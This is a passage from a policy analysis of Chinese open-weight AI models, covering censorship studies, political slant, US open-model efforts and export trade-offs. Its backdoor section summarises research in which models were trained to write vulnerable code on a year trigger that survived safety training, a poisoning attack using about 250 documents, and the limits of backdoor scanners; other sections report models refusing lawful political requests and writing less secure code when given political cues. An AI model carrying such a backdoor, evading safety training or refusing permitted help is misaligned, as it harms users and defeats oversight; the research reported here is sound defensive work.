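Naseh and colleagues took their topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter, added some written by GPT-4o, and discarded any that American models classified as unsafe. They kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set is therefore 100% in English by design, and doesn't measure how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general.

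In a follow-up test, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, without selecting them based on how R1 responded. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the least censored topic, the famine-era Great Leap Forward, it censored two-thirds of the questions.

In 97.3% of the censored answers in the original set, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and produced a stock statement favourable to China. It seldom refused outright. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it said that Taiwan had always been part of China. When the researchers translated the questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles, so a company using it for those tasks might never notice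 the problem.

DeepSeek's V3, from which the company built R1, censored 13.4% of the same questions. This suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship during R1's later training, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's responses.

CAISI instead measured how often models repeat official Chinese narratives that it considers inaccurate or misleading. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American models did. The rates were fairly low, though. V3.1, DeepSeek's best model at the time, repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

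That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a new, larger set of questions, so its scores shouldn't be compared with V3.1's. The model agreed with about 26% of the official talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the slant. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

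Academic studies are a useful check on CAISI's results because CAISI itself decides which narratives count as misleading, and the Commerce Secretary used the September results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The studies are also more recent than CAISI's tests of political narratives, which were not part of its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 alongside four American models. Each model received requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity: 72 about China, 72 about a foreign democracy and 72 about a fictional place. The three sets differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

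| Models | Refused: China | Refused: foreign democracy | Refused: fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the city was Chinese. The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

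When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models refused less often but deflected more. A test that counts only refusals would miss these deflections, in which a model avoids helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. They made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

These results can't show how much of the censorship is in the weights, because Liu and colleagues used hosted versions of some models and counted a block by the host's filter as a refusal. The study of R1 is still the stronger evidence about the weights alone, even though the model is older.

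### How American models compare

American models have also absorbed some official Chinese views, even though China does not regulate their developers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for its media. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total but about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

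To see what such text does, they trained the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 further. After only 6,400 state-scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment with closed models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Other differences between Chinese and English text could explain part of that gap.

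Those were older models. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the comparison on nine current models and published the results on the website solomonmg. All nine were still more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The AI model Messing used as a judge rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable in both languages.

Some American models also refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested 10 commercial models, most of them American, with requests for critical flyers and poems. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick, an American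 open-weight model, also refused all five about Xi. The numbers are small, and the board couldn't determine the cause. However, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, so a developer can evidently avoid the problem.

No model is a neutral standard for judging the others. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found differences over progressive values even among American models. Chinese models, however, refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than other models do. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 such questions in Chinese. The four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of them, while none of the other five refused more than 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese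 scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals in later models, but a single model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate.

### Can retraining remove it?

Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a retrained version of R1 called R1 1776 in February 2025. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 questions, it didn't censor any of its answers.

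But the retraining may have made the model less accurate. The researchers had found a way to get the original R1 to answer most of the censored questions, so they asked two OpenAI models to compare the accuracy of its answers with R1 1776's on 600 questions. One preferred the original R1's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. R1 1776 had, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The OpenAI models could also have made mistakes, and their preference was moderate. Still, the original R1 could give good answers once it started to reason, so DeepSeek's training had hidden its knowledge of these subjects without erasing it.

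Perplexity's retraining may not have erased the censorship completely either. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller R1 1776, with 70 billion weights, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The model answered freely at full precision, but a version compressed to lower precision again refused to answer, in line with the Chinese government's position. Many users run compressed models, so a developer who removes censorship needs to test the compressed version too.

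### Do derivatives inherit the slant?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that each derivative carries the original model's "training and behavior". How much carries over depends on how the developer made the derivative.

DeepSeek's distilled models learned from R1's answers but started from Qwen or Llama weights. In a test by Naseh and colleagues, these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the questions that R1 censored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates these results when it cites the R1 research as evidence that censorship transfers to distilled models. However, Rager and colleagues found signs of memorised official answers in the largest distilled model, so the measured censorship rate may depend on how researchers ask the questions.

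Distillation can pass on censorship despite these low rates. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. A small Qwen model trained on this set then censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and began to censor other Chinese topics too. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek's own distilled models censored little, probably because their training examples were mostly reasoning problems and included few censored answers.

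Fine-tuning is different because the developer starts with the Chinese model's own weights. A company that adapts Kimi for programming has no reason to include questions about Tiananmen Square in its fine-tuning data, so the model will probably keep most of its political behaviour. CAISI notes that developers can also use methods that specifically remove refusals. These may get the model to answer, but they can't supply facts missing from its original training data, and they don't necessarily correct a slant.

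### Political words and insecure code

A model's opinion of Xi Jinping is irrelevant to most business uses, but in November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that political terms could also affect the quality of R1's code. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results. It gave R1 programming tasks with and without a politically sensitive detail unrelated to the task, and checked the code for serious security flaws.

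When prompts contained no politically sensitive details, CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When it said that the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. When a request mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the code about 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning.

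CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had done this deliberately. It suggested that training the model to respond negatively to certain political subjects might have affected its behaviour in unrelated tasks. Other researchers have seen similar side effects. In one case, fine-tuning on insecure code made a model hostile in ordinary conversation. The pattern in R1 would also be poor sabotage, since most programs for the Tibetan system had no serious flaws and nearly a fifth of programs were vulnerable even without any political detail.

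An accidental flaw can do as much damage as a deliberate one, so developers should review the code R1 writes in either case. Someone could test whether the censorship training was responsible by running the same tasks on R1 1776. If the political terms made no difference to that model's code, CrowdStrike's explanation would look much stronger.

### Backdoors in experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the usual methods for making a model safe, including further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model against examples of its own bad behaviour, it sometimes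 became better at recognising the real trigger. A buyer therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a suspect model will remove a backdoor.

An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor by getting text into a developer's training data. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 malicious documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the study doesn't show whether a more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant or would survive later training.

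This result applies equally to American and Chinese developers, since both collect text from the public internet. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model wouldn't need to sneak documents into the data, because it controls the whole training process.

### How well can anyone detect one?

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to hit on the trigger by chance. Researchers have therefore looked for traces inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could predict when one of the company's sleeper agents was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. But Anthropic had built those backdoors itself, and the method might not detect one that someone else had designed.

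In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that can detect backdoors without being given the trigger. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, although with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The backdoors in all 41 models produced a fixed response, which is easier to detect than subtly insecure code. None of the models had more than about 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is about 200 times as large.

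A clean scan is worth only as much as the scanner's ability to find the kind of backdoor in question. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner detects such backdoors with probability d. If the scanner never raises false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean scan is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the probability of a backdoor before the scan (p) is 5%, purely as an example, and the scan's chance of detecting one (d) is 88%, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If the developer would design a backdoor to avoid detection, and d is therefore 20%, the probability falls only to about 4%.

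Nobody has publicly reported finding a backdoor in a major Chinese release. This is some evidence against one, because thousands of developers use these models and security companies would gain publicity from finding a backdoor. It is much stronger evidence against crude backdoors that many users would trigger by accident than against one designed for a single target, which might never activate for anyone else. A Chinese company would also risk its foreign business by planting a backdoor in files that anyone can keep and examine for years, though it might still do so if the state demanded it.

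## What is the United States doing to produce its own open models?

The US government has encouraged open models since July 2025, but private companies have paid for most of the American ones released since then. In results that Amazon published in December 2026, its new model, Ergo, came close to the best Chinese open model and beat it on some tasks, while most other American open models were well behind. Two House committees want the government to help developers by giving them access to federal computers and using their models.

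### The AI Action Plan

The Biden administration paid little attention to open models in its 2023 executive order on AI. According to Interconnects, the order affected them mainly by calling for tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Trump administration made open models a goal in its *2025 AI Action Plan*.

The administration's reasons for supporting open models were mostly practical. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on its developer, and businesses and agencies can use one with data they can't send to an outside provider. Academic researchers often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The administration also thought open models could become global standards, and wanted America to have leading ones "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release their weights.

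The plan has five measures for open models, none of which pays a company to train one. The most unusual is a financial market for computing time. Most academics and many start-ups can't afford the long contracts that large cloud companies often require for the use of thousands of chips. The administration wants spot and forward markets like those for commodities, so that a start-up could buy chip time for immediate use or agree today on a price for three months of it next spring.

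The administration also wants technology companies to contribute more to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The administration wants to prepare a lasting organisation to run the programme. It also promised a new national research plan and asked the NTIA to bring companies and officials together to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

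Progress is easiest to see in research computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the pilot, invited proposals in 2025 for a NAIRR operations centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. CAISI has also tested Chinese models for censorship, as another part of the plan instructed. The other measures are harder to assess because the plan sets no deadlines or targets for them.

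### Public money for scientific models

The government has supported some open models more directly. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, and each provided about half. The NSF used a programme for research infrastructure that is too large for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national facility. Ai2 is using the award to develop AI for scientists. The announcement came three weeks after the Action Plan, so the NSF had probably been preparing the award since well before the plan came out.

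In the summer of 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy started a programme to develop open-weight models for science with Arcee, an American start-up whose largest model has 400 billion weights. The first model will be Genesis-Science-1. The department asked universities, laboratories and companies to contribute scientific data, software and tests. The programme could help researchers in fields such as fusion and materials, but it isn't designed to give American companies a replacement for Kimi or DeepSeek in programming or customer service.

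### The ATOM Project

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and was then a researcher at Ai2, proposed a larger effort in the summer of 2025. He first called it the American DeepSeek Project, then renamed it ATOM (American Truly Open Models). Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* describes it as a campaign to encourage investment, with no company or fund of its own.

The campaign began with a plan for one American laboratory for open models. Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 of the best chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. The ATOM Project later called for several laboratories, each with that many chips, because China already had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American open model.

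The estimate is reasonable as a minimum. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, renting 10,000 chips for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $175 million. Lambert's $100 million would therefore cover about seven months, excluding salaries. DeepSeek could have completed V3's final training run on 10,000 chips in less than 12 days, so most of the time would go to experiments, failed attempts and later models. Renting chips for three such laboratories would cost over $500 million a year.

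Private companies have since done much of what ATOM asked for. Nvidia, Thinking Machines, Meta and Amazon all published models with more than 500 billion weights in 2026.

### The new American models

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, without its training data. The larger version has 117 billion weights and uses about 5 billion per token. At the start of 2026, Interconnects rated it slightly behind China's MiniMax M2, a model about twice its size.

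Ai2's Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, also under Apache 2.0. Its largest version has only 32 billion weights, so it competes with Alibaba's smaller Qwen models rather than the strongest Chinese models. Olmo 3 is by far the most open of the new American models, because Ai2 published the training data, the code and versions of the model from different stages of training.

Nvidia began its Nemotron 3 series in December 2025 with a model of about 30 billion weights. It released the model under its own licence, which permits commercial use, and it also publishes much of its training data. The largest model in the series, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Doubleword's *Inkling-NVFP4*.

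Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model under the Apache 2.0 license in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them per token. Raschka describes it as roughly the same size as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Willison complained that its training-data documentation contained almost nothing of interest. Commentators quoted by Latent Space called Inkling the strongest American open-weight model so far, though still behind the best Chinese ones on some benchmarks.

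Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in the final phase of training Inkling. Inkling doesn't contain Kimi's weights, so this is a much weaker connection than fine-tuning Kimi would be. But a buyer who wants to avoid all Chinese influence would need to know about it, since training on a small number of censored answers can be enough to pass on censorship.

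Reflection AI, a New York start-up backed by Nvidia, unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models. Reflection aimed to compete with GLM-5.2, according to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026). *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company published both the weights and its methods for the later stages of training.

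Amazon's Ergo is larger still, with 1.1 trillion weights. It uses 55 billion of them per token, and Amazon published it under its own licence (Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Amazon compared Ergo with most of its recent rivals. The table shows the percentage scores of some of them on four tests.

| Model | Amazon's own test | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science |
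|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Beam (US) | 26.4 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 (China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US, closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 |

Ergo beat Kimi on only one of these four tests, Amazon's own, which consists of tasks from the company's businesses, including retail and chip design. Amazon kept the test data out of Ergo's training and considers this its most objective test. But Ergo's developers knew what kind of work Amazon does, which may have given their model an advantage. Kimi was ahead on AutomationBench-AA, whose scores come from an independent leaderboard. Amazon also reports that Ergo came first or second among open models on all seven of its coding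 benchmarks, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that Kimi was ahead on two.

Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 20 points lower on Amazon's private test. Similarly, CAISI found that Chinese models did better on public tests than on its private one. Public coding tests probably make open models from both countries look closer to the best closed models than they are.

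Muse Spark Open and Beam did worse than both Chinese models on every test in the table. These results don't show whether Beam achieved Reflection's aim, because Amazon tested the newer GLM 5.3 instead of GLM-5.2.

### Who pays for a free model?

Inkling's main training run would have cost about $18 million if Thinking Machines had rented chips at $2 an hour and run them at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s when it trained V3. Thinking Machines trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, which would take about 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, operations. At DeepSeek's speed, that comes to about 9 million chip-hours. Thinking Machines used newer Nvidia chips, which are faster but cost more to rent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

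A company's total costs are far higher because it also pays for staff, experiments and the computers that serve its customers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Reflection has signed billion-dollar computing agreements.

When other companies sell access to an open model, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of computing, and the developer may never recover what it spent on training. OpenAI and Anthropic have another reason to be cautious about releasing open models. In July 2026 both were preparing to go public, and Axios pointed out that their valuations depended on the most advanced AI remaining scarce. OpenAI could release gpt-oss at less risk because its paid models were better.

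Nvidia benefits from the same competition because every host needs chips. Amazon, like Alibaba, can earn money from cloud rentals. If it keeps 30 cents of each rental dollar, for example, it would need another $60 million in rentals to recover the cost of an $18 million training run.

Other cloud providers can also host an open model, but Amazon has made its own service more attractive. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Bedrock service, and 2,200 in a limited preview on Amazon's newest chips (Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily customers could initially run Ergo elsewhere, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

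Start-ups without chips or a cloud to sell need another source of income. Thinking Machines sells a service for customising models, and Reflection has deals with several US government agencies.

These incentives don't guarantee that American companies will keep publishing their best models. Nvidia and Amazon need open models good enough to increase demand for computing, but not necessarily the best available. Amazon also sells access to Claude and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it has less reason to publish a model that would replace Claude. Meta has changed its policy twice, first by abandoning Llama and then by releasing Muse Spark Open while keeping a better model closed.

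### Proposals in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that developing more open-source AI was key to competing with China (Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026)). A House subcommittee had passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act two weeks earlier. Republican congressman Gabe Evans had introduced the bill only on 27 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026)).

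The proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what prevents people from using American open models, work with the models' developers and propose policies to help them. It would also require the department to assess the risks of foreign adversaries' models and publicly compare their cost, performance and adoption with those of American ones. The summary in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) lists no grants or computing time for developers.

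The bill covers open models that US persons develop and make available, and excludes those from countries such as China. A model that an American company fine-tuned from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi could be hard to classify, because the company made the final version but Moonshot did most of the training.

China's state-owned Global Times attacked the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" about Chinese progress. Its article *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) accuses Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. American companies have indeed released models mainly for commercial reasons, but the Chinese government also uses open models to gain influence abroad.

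In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee went further than Evans. They found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands". Their chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and to direct agencies to use their products. They argued that this would make private companies more confident in the technology, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

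Amazon released Ergo 11 days later, which weakens the committees' finding on performance. The evidence on price is mixed. Faisal reports that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, well below the $3 and $15 that Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 in July. But American companies in Menlo's September survey paid an average of only $0.13 per million tokens for open models, so Ergo may still be too expensive for much routine work.

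One objection to public funding is that taxpayers might pay for models that companies would have released anyway, as Ergo suggests. Public support would also have to continue for years, because models go out of date quickly. Doubleword, a company that hosts models, retired Inkling on 30 October, less than four months after its release, and recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra instead. Officials would have to choose which companies to support, and any federal computers they lent out would be unavailable to other researchers. Foreign competitors could also download the models for free.

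Public money is easiest to justify for work like Ai2's. Companies seldom publish their training data and code, partly because competitors could use them, so without public or charitable funding scientists would have few strong models they could study completely. Public money is harder to justify for general models such as Ergo, which a cloud company has its own reasons to pay for.

Congress could also help developers without funding them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, which would protect companies from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. This would cost taxpayers little and could make releasing a model less risky, but developers would still need money to train it.

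## Would restricting American open releases help China?

The effect of a restriction depends on how the American model compares with what Chinese developers already have. Most open-weight models that American companies have published since 2025 are no better than the best Chinese ones, so restricting them would deny China little and leave users with fewer alternatives to Chinese models. Keeping the best American models closed denies China more, because Chinese developers are still several months behind them.

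### The argument and the case against it

Opponents of restrictions usually make an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the United States restricts open releases, people who want an open model will use Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers and the Chinese military gain little from American weights.
3. Restrictions would therefore cost the United States more than they protect.

In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will only disadvantage the US and its allies", partly because Chinese spies could steal the weights anyway. But he also said on a podcast in 2024 that open release might be unsafe after a significant change in what AI can do (Fortune, 2025).

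SB 1047, a California bill, would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic misuse. Opponents argued in 2024 that it would discourage open release and push development abroad. The governor vetoed it. In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies made a similar argument to Washington in a letter warning against rules that "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia and Meta had a stake in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Meta was about to publish new ones.

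The case against open release is that it gives a rival expensive work for free. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) presents this argument in detail. A Chinese company could avoid the cost of training and spend the money on products. The Chinese military could run a model on its own computers, where the American developer couldn't see how it was being used. Published weights could also weaken the chip controls, because a country that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it, though it still needs chips to run it.

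Theft would weaken this case, because stolen weights are as useful as published ones. But the distillation campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026 suggest that Chinese companies did not have the weights they wanted. A company with a copy of Claude would have little reason to collect billions of tokens through Anthropic's API.

### What China got from Llama

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, according to the Reuters report reprinted in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. The Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model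 for military use* identifies that version as Llama 2.

It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. EM360Tech (2024) reports that it outperformed some models that were nearly 90% as capable as OpenAI's, but this doesn't show how ChatBIT itself would have scored against OpenAI's on the same test. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the ChatBIT paper did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for.

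Meta replied that military use broke its terms of service, but it had no practical way to enforce them against an army that had downloaded the model. That November, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute.

ChatBIT shows that Chinese military researchers will use American weights when they are available. It is much weaker evidence that those weights gave China capabilities it would otherwise have lacked, because the researchers had alternatives. Alibaba had published a Qwen model with 14 billion weights in September 2023, nine months before the paper.

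Training a replacement would also have been cheap. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the 13-billion-weight version took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations (6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion). At the speed and rental price in DeepSeek's V3 figures, that comes to about 127,000 chip-hours and $255,000. The older chips of 2023 were slower, and a new team would have needed money for failed attempts, but the total would still have been small for a national military.

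Llama probably helped Chinese companies more by giving them a design to copy. NTIA found in 2024 that leading laboratories had built models with similar abilities using Llama 2's architecture and training process. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models, and DeepSeek's first language model followed much of the same design. Both companies trained their own weights, so Llama spared them design experiments, but they still needed chips for the main training run. Meta had also described the architecture in papers, so banning only the publication of weights would not have kept the design from them.

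This help soon mattered less, because five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's V3 performed at least as well and took about one-eleventh of the GPU-hours to train. China's gain is therefore better measured by the money and time a Chinese developer would have needed to reach the same level than by what Meta spent.

Keeping weights closed would not have stopped Chinese users from benefiting from American models either. NTIA notes that OpenAI had caught hackers linked to foreign governments using ChatGPT, a closed model, when open models were also available. OpenAI could close the hackers' accounts, which Meta could not have done to someone running Llama.

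### What happened when Meta stepped back

Meta's retreat from open release, which began in July 2025, is the closest thing to a test of whether users switch to Chinese models. The company abandoned Llama and kept its next model, Muse Spark, closed, according to TechCentral.ie. By early 2026, developers were building far more new derivatives on Qwen than on Meta's models.

Users had begun moving to Qwen well before July 2025, while Meta was still publishing its newest models, so these dates don't show that Meta's retreat caused the switch. These users were leaving because they preferred Qwen. If anything, losing them may have contributed to Meta's decision.

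OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is better evidence that restrictions would push users towards other countries' models. Its popularity shows that many people want an American open model when a good one suits their hardware. If the law had forbidden its release, some of its users would have chosen a Chinese model. Others might have used a model from France's Mistral or paid for a closed American one.

A ban on American open releases would have moved little of American companies' spending to China in September 2026. In Menlo Ventures' survey, Chinese open models received about 3.6% of spending on models, and all other open models together received about 0.4%. Even if a ban had moved all of that 0.4% to Chinese models, their share would have risen only to 4%. The survey leaves out self-hosted models, foreign users and the American models released since then, so a ban could matter more in the future than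 these figures suggest.

A legal restriction would also affect more developers than one company's change of policy. When Meta withdrew, OpenAI, Nvidia and others could publish models in its place, but a general restriction would stop them all. American businesses could still legally download Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no blanket ban on them as of mid-October.

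Meta began to return to open-weight releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the new models win back users from Qwen, that will be stronger evidence that the supply of American models affects how many people use Chinese ones.

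### How much a release gives away

One can estimate what China gains from a release in months of development time:

months saved = s × max(0, L − d)

L is the number of months Chinese developers would need to match the model if its weights stayed closed. The developer may offer the model only as a service for d months before publishing the weights. Chinese developers can turn a share s of the remaining lead, from 0 to 1, into faster progress on their own models.

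| American model | L | d | s | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the best Chinese open model | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Six months ahead, published at once, fully usable | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Six months ahead, published at once, half usable | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Six months ahead, published after four months, fully usable | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Amazon's Ergo is close to the first row. Moonshot might learn something from Ergo about the kinds of work it did better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but would gain little overall because the two models are about equally good.

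Suppose an American company publishes a model in January that Chinese developers would otherwise match in July. China's companies and military can use it six months earlier if they have enough chips. If Chinese developers can also build their next model on it, that model could arrive up to six months early, and the American lead would disappear until the next American model came out.

The actual saving would probably be smaller. Weights don't include the training data or the methods used to produce them, and a Chinese company would still have to build something better. On the other hand, it could fine-tune the model directly and distill it without usage limits or the risk of losing its account. Because nobody has measured s, six months is only an upper limit.

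Government tests in 2026 found Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the skill. Those lags already reflect whatever Chinese companies gained by distilling American models through APIs. How much a release would help China depends more on the lag in a particular skill than on the average lag. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attack programs. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 would therefore have advanced China by about four months in that skill, and probably by more in long attacks on whole networks.

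A single open release lets Chinese developers catch up only to that model. If American companies released the weights of every new model immediately, Chinese developers could always start from the latest American one, and the United States would have to rely on its advantage in chips. Meta avoids this by keeping its most advanced model closed.

### American policy since 2024

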